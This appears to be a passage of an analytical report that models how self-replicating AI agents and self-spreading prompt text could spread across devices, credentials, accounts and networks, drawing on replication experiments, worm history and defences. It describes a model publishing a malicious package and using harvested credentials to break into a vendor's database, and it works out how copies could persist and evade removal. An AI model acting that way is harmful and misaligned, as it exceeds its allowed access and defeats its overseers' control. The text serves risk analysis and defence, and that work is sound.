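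Rented machines mostly use chips already counted in the total, so adding them would count those chips twice. They need a separate row because agents get access to them by paying, which makes H depend on a budget. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, a population with $10,000 a day can occupy about 208 machines, however many the cloud companies own. It can grow beyond that only if the copies earn money or somebody gives them more.

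These figures also apply only to agents that need hardware for their own weights. For self-spreading text, H is the number of agents that people have already installed.

### One model on fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman's study, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, tested the low end of this range by trying a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, these included small Nvidia Jetson boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a Google TPU, AMD's MI300X data-centre chip and a PC with an RTX 4090. The model set up inference on all but one of the nine, so a population of agents would not need one particular kind of machine.

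According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the 9-billion-parameter model set up inference in 45% of attempts, and in 61 to 84% when each generation left notes for the next. Success rates declined in Palisade's chains of copies, but these results suggest that a line of copies could get better at setting up hosts without any change to its weights.

The television boxes were a test of cheap hardware. Each had at most 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, so the researchers put two of its layers on each of fifteen boxes. Layers are stages of the model's arithmetic that run in sequence, so every token had to pass through all fifteen boxes. The model ran successfully at 0.39 tokens per second.

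At that speed, one model produces about 34,000 tokens a day. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that it would take Gemma 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host at the boxes' speed, and the smaller Qwen model 28 to 51 hours. If generating tokens takes up all of that time, Gemma needs roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per set-up. This gives a simple way to put habitat quality into the model. If a new copy takes W tokens of work and its parent's host produces v tokens an hour, the placement rate cannot be higher than

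b = p v / W

where p is again the probability that an attempt succeeds. A machine that produced 50 tokens a second would get through the same work in 33 to 70 minutes, about 128 times faster than the fifteen boxes. That is close to the 30 to 60 minutes per copy in Air and colleagues' experiments, although their agents used other models and had to do more than set up inference.

Splitting a model over many devices also makes each copy fragile. If owners unplug or clean each box after 30 days on average, a group of fifteen loses a box every two days. Gemma needs three to six days to set up a new group, so most groups would break before reproducing. The population would shrink unless copies kept spare boxes or could quickly replace lost ones. An equally slow copy running on a single machine with the same 30-day lifetime would have time for about five to ten attempts to reproduce.

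Anthropic also considered what a fleet the size of Kimwolf could do. At fifteen boxes per model, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Tom's Hardware reports that, at the measured speed, they would together provide as much computing capacity as about 40 H100 chips. Centrum.cz describes this as an upper limit. The measured boxes shared a local network and had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware points out is a lot for such a cheap device. A real fleet would be spread over many homes and include many weaker boxes, so it would do worse.

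If there are four million data-centre chips as good as the H100, 40 of them, or one in every 100,000, would match all two million boxes. Almost all the habitat would therefore be in people's homes if we counted devices, but in data centres if we counted computing capacity. The better measure depends on the purpose. Computing capacity limits how much work the population can do and how fast it can grow. The number of separate hosts affects how hard it is to remove every copy, and 133,000 slow copies in as many places are much harder to find than 40 chips in one room.

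Tom's Hardware is unimpressed by the fleet and calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work, even at 28 hours each. The arithmetic is right, but the calendar time would be shorter because copies work in parallel. Starting from one copy, the population reaches about 133,000 after 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that takes about seven to fifteen weeks if every attempt succeeds and nobody removes anything. If each of a copy's fifteen boxes needs its own full set-up, it takes two to four years, and most of the boxes would probably have been replaced by then.

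### The gap between capable models and small ones

A copy has to do more than set up inference. To test the whole sequence, Anthropic built a network of eight simulated Android devices with no login protection. The only open-weight model that got through it on its own was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. According to Tom's Hardware, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

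This is a poor guide to a real population because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could not have continued the chain. The other open-weight models could not complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing them, and they did not make good use of the option to ask a larger model for help. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that their result is an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were unprotected.

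The study therefore describes a minimum model size, which is the smallest that can reliably complete the whole sequence, and a maximum, which is the largest that the target devices can hold. The minimum is currently far above the maximum. A terabyte of weights would need at least thirteen H100s, or about 250 television boxes if all 4 gigabytes on each were free.

Anthropic's forecast that the two could meet by the end of 2026 is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one measure of general ability. The researchers extrapolated the progress that models with up to about 30 billion parameters have made on this index. According to the Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the company expects small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

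There are several reasons to be careful with this forecast. It assumes that general test scores predict performance on a long practical task in which one mistake can ruin an attempt. It also sets the target by a model's success on unprotected devices, so the level needed on ordinary ones is probably higher. Even if the forecast is right, a capable 30-billion-parameter model would be too big for a single television box and would have to run across a group of them at a fraction of a token per second, so speed would remain a problem. The forecast is more worrying for gaming PCs, which can hold such a model on one card and run it at a useful speed.

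Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take the study. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. The figure of 40 H100-equivalents supports his point, at least for this type of host. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the scenario is reasonable to consider but warns against treating it as a prediction, since nobody knows how likely it is.

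Tom's Hardware also objects that sending gigabytes of weights between devices would create a lot of traffic and be easy to spot. But a population of agents doesn't need weights on every device. As the article notes, ordinary code could do the routine work and call on a model only when something unexpected happened. Most devices would then run only that code and depend on a few powerful ones to run the model.

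### A network with two kinds of host

Guan and colleagues' worm, from a team led by the University of Toronto, worked this way, with a model that fits on a single GPU. On average, it found 31.3 weaknesses in each run, took control of 23.1 of the 33 test machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. So about 88% of the machines that the worm controlled also got a copy, and most of the failures came before that point. (Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the ratio of 23.1 to 31.3.)

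The copies formed chains of 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. These chains are longer than Palisade's, so they are better evidence that a population can keep going. The runs also varied quite a lot around the average of 20.4 machines, with a standard deviation of about three, if that is what the paper's plus-or-minus figure means.

Guan and colleagues report that the worm reached half the network in about five days, which is four doublings from a single machine, or one every 30 hours or so. The worm was slow mainly because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. The researchers describe the network as a worst case because nothing separated one part of it from another.

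The model can be adapted to two kinds of host. Suppose that inference is the bottleneck, so that each GPU host supports b new copies an hour, including those placed by the weaker machines it serves. Suppose also that a share g of new copies land on machines with a GPU. Copies on the other machines add to the total but bring no new inference. If G is the number of occupied GPU hosts and free hosts are plentiful, then

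dG/dt = (g b − m) G

The whole population grows at the same rate as G, because the number of weak hosts settles at a fixed multiple of G. With b = 0.5, no removals and every tenth copy on a GPU host, the population doubles about every 14 hours. If every host had a GPU, it would double every 1.4 hours.

With removals, the population grows only if g is greater than m/b. At b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, more than a fifth of new copies have to land on GPU hosts. This is Lande's threshold again, with GPU hosts as the suitable patches, and it has the same weakness, because a copy that can tell which machines have a GPU can target those first and raise g above the share of GPU hosts in the network. Weak hosts can also raise g, since each may hold a password or connection that leads to a stronger machine. When GPU hosts have spare inference capacity, weak hosts also raise b by making their own attempts.

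The Toronto results make the gap between floor and ceiling look smaller than Anthropic's do. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, not reasoning ability. When their scaffolding supplied the missing information at each step, a single-GPU model managed several generations. The success rates in this test and Anthropic's are not comparable because the networks and software differed. Still, the floor evidently depends on scaffolding as well as model size. Models may already be small enough and capable enough for machines with one good GPU, at least on a network full of known weaknesses.

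### How the number of hosts changes

Several trends will push H up or down over the years. Models of a given ability are getting smaller, so weaker machines can run them and strong machines can run them faster. If a 13-billion-parameter model could do the work that now takes 26 billion parameters, it would fit on eight television boxes instead of fifteen. Two million boxes could then hold 250,000 copies instead of 133,000, and each group would lose a box about half as often.

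The number of chips is also growing, and Guan and colleagues expect a worm to have more computing power available as more consumer devices become able to run models. An agent would take less time to set up on machines whose owners already run models on them, because the weights and software are already there.

Repairs reduce the number of possible hosts, though a single repair matters less for an agent than it did for Code Red. Code Red needed one particular flaw, so every owner who fixed it removed a host. An agent that can use many weaknesses loses a host only when the owner has fixed all the ones it can use. It can also gain hosts as new flaws become public. The Toronto worm read public advisories during its run and used them to exploit three weaknesses that researchers had disclosed in 2026, after its model's training had ended.

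H depends on how quickly new flaws appear and how quickly owners fix them. If new flaws open 1,000 suitable machines a day and each stays open for 30 days on average, about 30,000 are open at any time. If owners fixed them in 15 days on average, about 15,000 would be open. H also rises if an agent learns to use older or more obscure flaws, even if owners make repairs just as quickly.

Owners also use their machines. A data-centre chip is expensive, so its owner tries to keep it busy, and a copy running on it slows down work that somebody is paying for. A gaming card may be idle most of the day, but its owner will notice if games start to stutter in the evening. The number of hosts therefore depends on how much capacity nobody is using or watching, and doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. The best hosts may also have the highest removal rates. A copy in a data centre that takes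 one hour per attempt and succeeds 19% of the time, like the larger Qwen model in Palisade's first test, has to survive just over five hours on average to replace itself. Gemma on its fifteen boxes would have to survive at least three days, even if it never failed.

All these changes take months or years, while the population in most of the examples above doubles in hours or days. The population would therefore stay close to its ceiling, H(1 − m/b), as the ceiling moved. If H doubled in a year, so would the number of copies, as long as b and m stayed the same. But if a new model suddenly let gaming PCs host agents, there would be millions of empty machines and only a few copies, so the population could grow exponentially through many doublings.

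## What decides which machines a copy can reach?

H counts every machine that some access route can open, but a particular copy can usually open only a few of them. The well-mixed model leaves out this limit. A copy can reach another machine if something held on its current one opens it, regardless of distance, so it may be able to reach a machine in another country but not one on the next desk.

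These links form an access network, a graph with an arrow from machine A to machine B wherever something held on A gives access to B. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) drew such a graph for a real company-sized network, with an arrow wherever a credential available on one machine gives administrator rights on another. An intruder could follow a path of several arrows by using the credentials available on each machine along the way.

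### A small access network

Suppose there are seven machines with these links:

```
F → A → B → D → E
        ↓
        C           G
```

| Machine | Where it is | What it holds | Steps from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | laptop in Leeds | password for B | 0 |
| B | rented GPU server in Singapore | keys to C and D | 1 |
| C | storage server in Frankfurt | nothing | 2 |
| D | rented GPU server in Toronto | key to E | 2 |
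| E | rented GPU server in São Paulo | nothing | 3 |
| F | desktop next to A in Leeds | password for A | unreachable |
| G | GPU server in the same rack as B | nothing | unreachable |

A copy that starts on A is one step from a machine in Singapore but can never reach the desktop beside A. G shares a rack with B but belongs to another company, and no machine here holds a key to it. Unlike distance in kilometres, the number of steps can also depend on direction, since F can reach A but A cannot reach F.

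If every step takes an hour and always succeeds, copies occupy A to E after three hours. Growth then stops, although G would be an excellent host. If the first copy started on F, copies could eventually occupy six machines, and if it started on E, only one. The maximum number of occupied machines therefore depends on where the first copy starts, unlike in the logistic model. The placement rate also varies. A copy on C has no machine to try, so its rate is zero even while E is still empty.

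### Four routes into a machine

The same computers can form several networks. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) compares four. The first links any two internet addresses that can communicate, so within a company nearly every address is linked to every other. The second covers 382 machines at a large corporation and links two machines if the same person has administrator rights on both. The other two link people through their email address books and through the messages they actually exchange. The worm Nimda could spread over either of the first two networks, so which machines it could reach depended on the worm as well as on the computers.

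For AI agents there are four main routes, and the number of machines each one opens grows in a different way.

A shared software flaw exposes many machines at once. If 10,000 machines run the same faulty program, a copy on any one of them can reach all the others, which makes about 100 million arrows. The well-mixed model fits this case best, as it did for Code Red. An owner who repairs one machine removes all the arrows into it.

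The copy still has to find those machines. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which a configuration mistake gave models internet access. In one, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded the company was real, so one in 9,000 is only a rough guide to how rare such openings are.

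A credential gives access to a few specific machines, usually the ones its owner needs for work. It adds only a few arrows to the network, but a copy that holds the credential doesn't have to search, so its placement rate is p/T from the start.

Figures on ordinary break-ins give some idea of how often people use each of these two routes. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, and through stolen credentials in 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credentials had never before lost the top spot in the report's 19-year history, though some of their fall comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 32% for flaws in the intrusions the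 security firm investigated in 2025, and SecurityWeek reports 9% for stolen credentials.

These percentages describe only the first step of a break-in. Passwork, a company that sells password software, reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches. If the two figures are comparable, intruders in about a quarter of breaches used credentials only after they got inside. This suggests a network in which flaws often lead into an organisation and credentials link many of the machines within it. Links also run between organisations. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party. These figures describe human intruders, who choose their targets for money or secrets, so an agent looking for GPUs might use the routes in different proportions.

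With paid accounts, a population can rent as many machines as its money and the provider's identity checks allow. The $10,000 a day in the earlier example could pay for 208 machines. If the provider lets each new account run only eight machines, the population needs 26 accounts to spend that money. If it can get only five accounts past the provider's checks, it can rent only 40 machines, however much money it has.

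In 2025, Black and colleagues used RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test suite, and found that models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with the providers' identity checks. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This makes the model sound closer to self-sufficiency than it is, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would reach the same score if attempts are independent. In a population model, p is the single-attempt success rate.

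Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and one of Anthropic's incidents provides more recent, though much less systematic, evidence. Claude Mythos 5 needed an account with PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. An account required an email address, and the email providers it tried first required a phone number. The model could neither get a number for free nor find money for one, but it eventually registered with a free email provider. The checks stopped it several times, but their effect on the population depends on the weakest provider that serves the purpose, because a copy needs to get past only one. Opening a free account is also much easier than renting GPUs, which requires a way to pay.

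The fourth route is a distribution channel, such as a software registry, through which a copy can reach the machines of anyone who installs what the channel distributes. Mythos 5 used its account to publish a malicious package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems took it down. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that the model used credentials from one of the 15 systems to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but now concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it.

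The 15 systems ran a small program rather than a copy of the model, so none of them counts as a host. The rate of 15 an hour is also a poor basis for a forecast, because some of the installations came from automatic scanners, which would not keep installing the same package. The number of machines a channel reaches depends on its audience. A package that people already install 100,000 times a day would reach about 4,200 machines in an hour, with no extra work by the publisher.

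The incident also shows how routes can combine. A free account led to a registry, the registry to 15 machines, and one of those machines to a database at a company that the model had not been looking for. In the seven-machine example, if C, F and G shared a software flaw, a copy on A could reach every machine. An agent that can use several routes can move across their combined networks, so places that are disconnected under one route may be connected by another.

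### How many further machines each new one opens

Whether a population keeps spreading through an access network depends on c, the average number of new machines that each newly reached machine gives access to. If c is below one, chains of copies run out of new machines to reach. In this kind of network, R₀ cannot exceed c, however quickly copies work and however long they survive.

The average number of links per machine can be a misleading substitute for c. Powell's network had 3,389 machines, after he merged near-identical ones, and 8,747 one-way links, or about 2.6 from each machine. The average machine could reach only 2.9 others in any number of steps. If the links had led to random machines, an intruder could have reached 2.6 machines in one step, about 7 more in the next and 18 in the one after. But a large share of the links led to the same two machines, each with 1,853 incoming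 links, and those two seem to have given access to few others. Powell concludes that it was hard to move around his network by this route.

About 1.5% of the machines were unusually good spreaders, much better connected than the average machine. Two of the best could each reach 80 others, one mainly through 73 direct links and the other through chains of up to five steps. A copy that started on a random machine would probably miss all of these spreaders and soon get stuck.

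Powell then added the accounts of network administrators, whose credentials may remain on a machine while they are logged in to it. Over seven days of records, these sessions left usable credentials on 362 machines, about a tenth of the total. The number of arrows rose from 8,747 to 547,334, about 1,500 more for each of those machines. The same network can therefore be almost impassable or almost fully connected, depending on who is logged in where. Powell stresses that his numbers describe one network and have no general significance, but the contrast is probably common, since administrators need wide access.

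Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, give a simple formula for the tipping point. Suppose there are n computers and m credentials, and each computer holds d credentials picked at random. Each credential is then on about dn/m computers. A copy that arrives on a new computer by using one credential finds d − 1 others there, and each of those leads to dn/m more machines. So

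c = d (d − 1) n/m

If c is below 1, every connected group of computers stays tiny. If c is above 1, one group contains a fixed share of the network. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 credentials, c is 0.6 when each computer holds three credentials, 1.2 when it holds four and 2 when it holds five. Going from three credentials per computer to four can therefore join many small groups into one large one.

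Hagberg and colleagues replayed login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where about 8,300 users logged in to about 9,900 computers on a working day. They limited how many users' credentials each computer could keep and how many computers each user could be logged in to. The largest connected group had 1,476 computers with both limits at five, and 26 with both at three.

Limiting only the computers shrank the largest group gradually rather than suddenly, because a few users log in to a great many machines and keep them connected. The researchers say that limiting users may be impractical, and their replay assumes that people would not change their habits in response. Their graph also ignores the direction of the links, so a copy starting at one machine may reach only part of its group. Even so, the replay supports the formula quite well. The size of the largest group depends much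 more on the number of credentials on each machine than on the number of machines.

A few machines or users often hold a network together, but protecting only those may not stop an epidemic. Balthrop and colleagues calculate that stopping one would require protecting roughly the best-connected 10% of members in their address-book network and 87% in their email-traffic network. In their other two networks, the links are so dense that protecting the best-connected machines would be useless. Powell found that removing one machine cut off around 20% of the main connected part of his network, but about 80% stayed joined together.

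One recommended defence is to limit how many new connections a computer can make in a given time. The Nimda worm tried about 400 new machines a second, while a normal computer contacts new web servers no more than about once a second, so a limit at the normal rate would stretch a one-day outbreak to over a year. The limit would do little against an agent that already holds credentials, because such an agent needs very few new connections and, at one a second, could make 2,700 in the 45 minutes it takes to set up a copy.

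### Text that spreads through shared files

For self-spreading text, the links of the access network are messages or files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates this for personal assistants that have separate private memories and no way to contact each other. One assistant reads a file that contains the text, remembers the text and repeats it in a file that it later writes for its user. The text reaches a second assistant when a colleague asks that assistant to read the new file. The network therefore depends on which files people share and have their assistants read.

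The largest simulations had 30 people, each with an assistant, and lasted up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran three such groups with each of four models and started the text in three places each time. The text reached 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of all transmissions, while 53% of the affected assistants passed the text to nobody. The three largest spreaders passed it directly to 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. Assistants whose files had many readers tended to receive the text earlier, but they were no more likely to adopt it. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers eventually carried it, compared with 92% of the others. The differences between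 models were larger. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant passed the text to more than three others, and the top 20% caused only 49% of transmissions.

The text spread slowly because assistants rarely came across it. Depending on the model, 69–100% of the assistants that read an affected file adopted the text, but only 18–55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained it. In each run, 77 to 148 of the 870 possible writer–reader pairs shared at least one file. These groups were therefore far from well-mixed, unlike the population in *AgentWorm*'s projection.

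The number of affected assistants grew at a roughly constant rate of about one every two steps. At first, each affected assistant passed the text to an average of 1.66 others (between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model), and the median generation interval, the time from receiving the text to passing it on, was about ten steps. Starting from three affected assistants, those figures would give about 5 new cases in the first ten steps, 8 in the next ten and 14 in the ten after that, enough to reach all 30 assistants by step 30. The actual runs took more than 50 steps. Among assistants affected between steps 16 and 30, the average number of onward transmissions had dropped to between 0.4 and 0.9.

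The researchers suggest that growth was linear because spread depends on how often people exchange files and because the supply of unaffected assistants runs out. Limited file exchange explains slow growth better than linear growth, since growth should speed up as more carriers write affected files. The shrinking supply matters more in a group this small. Three affected assistants can double little more than three times before reaching all 30, so an exponential curve hardly had time to appear. In a network of thousands, early growth could still be exponential, with a doubling time of around 14 steps if the same figures held.

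The results also call for caution because the users were simulated and each model had only three large runs. A single assistant that infected 19 others raised the early average for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Revoking a password or an account

Changing one password or revoking one key can cut a copy off from a single machine or from nearly all of them. In the seven-machine example, if the owner of C revokes the key that B holds, a copy starting on A can reach three other machines instead of four. Revoking the key to D puts both D and E out of reach. Changing the password for B cuts the copy off from all four.

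Revoking a key is much less effective when there is a second path. If C also held a key to D, revoking B's key would only move D from two steps away to three. If a copy is already running on D, revoking B's key does not remove it, and it can still go on to E. Revoking a credential lowers the placement rate b by taking away targets, but m rises only if somebody also finds and shuts down the copies that have already spread.

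Powell tested a single rule that stopped accounts belonging to one machine from logging in to others remotely on his real network. The spreader that relied on long chains could then reach 3 machines instead of 80. The one with 73 direct links could still reach 67, because most of its access came through group permissions that the rule did not affect.

Closing a provider account is more drastic because it shuts down the machines as well as cutting off access. If B, D and E in the example all run on one account, closing it removes all three, along with any copies on them. A copy on A would then have no other machine it could reach, and C could not be reached from any machine.

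The model assumes that each copy disappears independently, so it must be changed to represent this kind of removal. Suppose a provider closes an account after ten days on average. The average loss is a tenth of the copies per day, whether they share one account or are spread over ten. But the population ends after ten days on average if it has one account, and after about 29 days if it has ten that close independently and no new ones are opened.

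If copies can open new accounts, the account becomes the unit that reproduces, much as a patch does in Levins's model. The population persists only if each account leads, on average, to more than one new account before it closes. If the average is 1.5, a population on a single account still has a two-in-three chance of dying out early, while one spread over ten accounts has a chance of about 2%. The 2% figure assumes that accounts close independently. If all ten use the same payment card and the provider closes them together, the population is as likely to die out as one on a single account.

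Self-spreading text can depend on one service in the same way. In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants sent their files through an outside server that restored the full text, so blocking that server would have affected every carrier at once. The researchers tested a version without the server on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Assistants that had the text in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step of a chain, and out of about 65% at the second and third.

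Clearing one assistant's memory would achieve less than deleting an affected file, because the next affected file the assistant reads can bring the text back. Files can also keep spreading the text long after their authors have finished with them. In one run, one file passed the text directly to 14 assistants over 41 steps, and those assistants and the ones they affected made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. Deleting that file early would probably have prevented many of those 22 cases, though some of the assistants might have picked up the text from another file.

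## When does bandwidth limit the spread?

A copy that holds a key to another machine still has to get the weights there. The cycle time T, which sets the placement rate b = p/T, has four parts:

T = time to find a host + time to enter it + time to transfer the weights + time to set up the new copy

Bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second) mainly affects how long an agent's transfer takes. If the transfer takes 5 minutes of a 50-minute cycle, an infinitely fast connection would shorten the cycle by only a tenth. If it takes 13 hours of a 14-hour cycle, doubling the connection speed would nearly halve the cycle.

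Transfers matter even less if a copy can work on its next target while the files are moving. With 45 minutes of other work and a 16-minute transfer, the cycle takes 61 minutes if the steps run one after another and 45 if they overlap. When they overlap, bandwidth affects growth only if the transfer takes longer than the other work.

### How long a transfer takes

The weights leave through the parent's upload link and arrive through the new host's download link, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

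transfer time = file size / speed of the slower link

File sizes are usually in bytes and link speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The largest model in Palisade's experiments is 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits. The times in the table are for a transfer that uses the whole link, so real transfers would take somewhat longer.

| File size | 10 gigabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 100 megabits/s | 20 megabits/s | Speed at which it takes 45 minutes |
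|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 GB (9 billion parameters) | 4 seconds | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 13 megabits/s |
| 13 GB (26 billion) | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.4 hours | 39 megabits/s |
| 119 GB (122 billion) | 95 seconds | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours | 350 megabits/s |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 3 gigabits/s |

The last column shows the break-even speed if the rest of the cycle takes 45 minutes, which is a reasonable guess because copies in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes each. In the main experiment, both containers ran on the same server, so the weights never crossed an outside link and nearly all of the time probably went on other work.

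Suppose an agent with the 119-gigabyte model succeeds in one attempt out of three and does the steps one after another. Its population doubles every 2.4 hours with links of 1 gigabit per second and every 1.9 hours with links of 10 gigabits per second, so a network ten times faster shortens the doubling time by only about a fifth. On slower links, the population doubles every 8 hours at 100 megabits per second and every 34 hours at 20 megabits per second. A copy on the slowest link would have to survive for about 42 hours on average to replace itself, compared with three hours at 1 gigabit per second.

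Even so, bandwidth excludes few hosts that have enough memory. Links of 20 megabits per second are mostly home upload links, while the 119-gigabyte model needs hardware found mostly in data centres, where links of a gigabit per second or more are common. Bandwidth would exclude exceptions such as a good GPU server in an office with a slow connection.

A slow link slows the spread of the smaller models that fit on home computers but doesn't prevent it. A gaming PC with a 20-megabit upload link needs 1.4 hours to send the 13-gigabyte model, which would roughly triple a 45-minute cycle. Television boxes need days of inference to set up a copy, so an extra hour or two hardly matters. The Toronto worm's population took about 30 hours to double on its test network. Even an 80-gigabyte file takes only 11 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, so a faster network would barely have shortened the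 doubling time.

A slow link may also lower the success rate p, because a long transfer gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each located the weights in 35 runs, but Opus 4 copied them in only 8 of those runs, while Opus 4.6 copied them every time. Both had to move the same 119 gigabytes in the same set-up, so the difference came from how well the agents handled the transfer, not from the speed of the link. A slower link would probably also cause more of the time-outs that ended some runs.

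### Slammer, 2003

Spreading programs can also fill the links they depend on. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, spread among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the program was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information that every packet of data needs. It fitted in a single packet and was about 300 million times smaller than the 119-gigabyte model.

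Slammer sent this packet to random addresses without first checking whether a computer was there. Code Red, the 2001 worm, opened a connection to each address instead, and had to wait for a reply or give up before it could use that connection for another address. The number of addresses Code Red could try per second was therefore roughly

s = connections open at once / average waiting time

With 100 connections and an average wait of 20 seconds, for example, a program makes five tries a second, and a faster link would not help. Slammer didn't wait, so its search rate depended on the link:

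s = link speed / size of one try

At 100 megabits per second and 404 bytes per try, a copy could make about 31,000 tries a second. The highest rate Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000 a second. The average copy made about 4,000 a second in the early phase, compared with about six for a Code Red copy.

The search formula, b = spH/Ω, predicts Slammer's growth quite well. With 4,000 tries a second, 75,000 vulnerable computers and 4.3 billion addresses, a copy infects about 4.2 computers a minute if every try on a vulnerable one succeeds, so the population doubles about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, during the first minute. The formula gives 8.5 seconds if about 88,000 computers were vulnerable, and the researchers treat 75,000 as a minimum because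 their monitors could not detect every infected machine.

The same formula explains why a faster search makes rarer hosts worth looking for. At Slammer's speed, a worm that searches at random could infect about 20,000 vulnerable computers in under an hour. Moore and colleagues point out that people had thought a flaw shared by fewer computers than that was too rare for such a worm.

After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together making 55 million infection attempts a second, and growth slowed because many networks had no capacity left. About 14,000 copies could have produced that total at the early rate of 4,000 a second each, but the worm went on to infect at least 75,000 computers. Later copies added much less to the total than early ones because they shared links that were already full.

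Once the links are full, the total number of tries per second stays roughly constant however many copies there are, so the population can grow at most linearly instead of exponentially. This protected few computers from Slammer, which infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, because by the time its links filled up it was already making enough tries to find most of the rest quickly.

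An agent is much less likely to fill a link by searching, because it makes so few tries, but it could fill one by sending its weights. If an office has a 1-gigabit outside connection, at most 3.8 copies of the 119-gigabyte model can leave through it each hour. If each copy in the office would otherwise place one outside every two hours, eight copies are enough to fill the connection, and a hundred copies could still send out only 3.8 an hour. The office's internal network might be much faster, in which case the agent could spread quickly within the office but slowly beyond it.

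### Weights that anyone can download

If the weights are public, a new host can download them from a site such as Hugging Face, so the parent's upload link no longer matters. The parent only has to send the agent program and its instructions, which are tiny by comparison. In Air and colleagues' experiments, some agents did this without prompting from the researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 most often.

The difference is largest for home connections, which often download much faster than they upload. Suppose two gaming PCs each download at 200 megabits per second and upload at 20. Sending the 13-gigabyte model from one to the other takes 1.4 hours, but downloading it from a store takes about 9 minutes. That is well below 45 minutes, so the transfer is no longer the longest part of the cycle.

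Downloads also remove the limit on how many copies one parent can supply at a time. A parent with a 20-megabit upload link would take 14 hours to send the 13-gigabyte model to ten hosts. If the hosts download it themselves, all ten can have it within 9 minutes, because each uses its own link and a large store can serve them all at once. Finding and entering ten hosts still takes time, so the population grows faster only if copies have a supply of machines they can enter.

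In exchange, the population depends on the store, whose operator could remove the model or limit how much each visitor can download. Unlike closing a provider account, closing the store would not shut down any existing copy. Copies that have the weights could still send them directly to new hosts, but at the transfer times in the table. Removing the 13-gigabyte model would lengthen the cycle between two such gaming PCs from about 54 minutes to 2.2 hours, slowing the spread by a factor of about two and a half, provided that no other site offered the same file.

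A modified model may not be in any store. If someone has trained a public model further to make it better at copying itself, the parent has to send the modified version to new hosts unless somebody publishes it. Some modifications come as much smaller files that work alongside the original weights, in which case the parent could send only those.

### Weights inside a guarded network

The weights of private models such as Claude are not in any public repository. Before a copy could run anywhere else, the weights would have to leave the company's systems, and developers are trying to slow down that first transfer.

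In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, which limit how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps its model weights. The controls were part of the ASL-3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Because the weights are so large, stealing them under these limits would take a long time and produce unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic aims to set the limits so low that it would notice a theft before the weights were out, even if the attacker had already taken over much of its network.

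How low that is depends on the size of the file and the time it takes to notice:

highest safe speed = file size / time needed to notice and block the transfer

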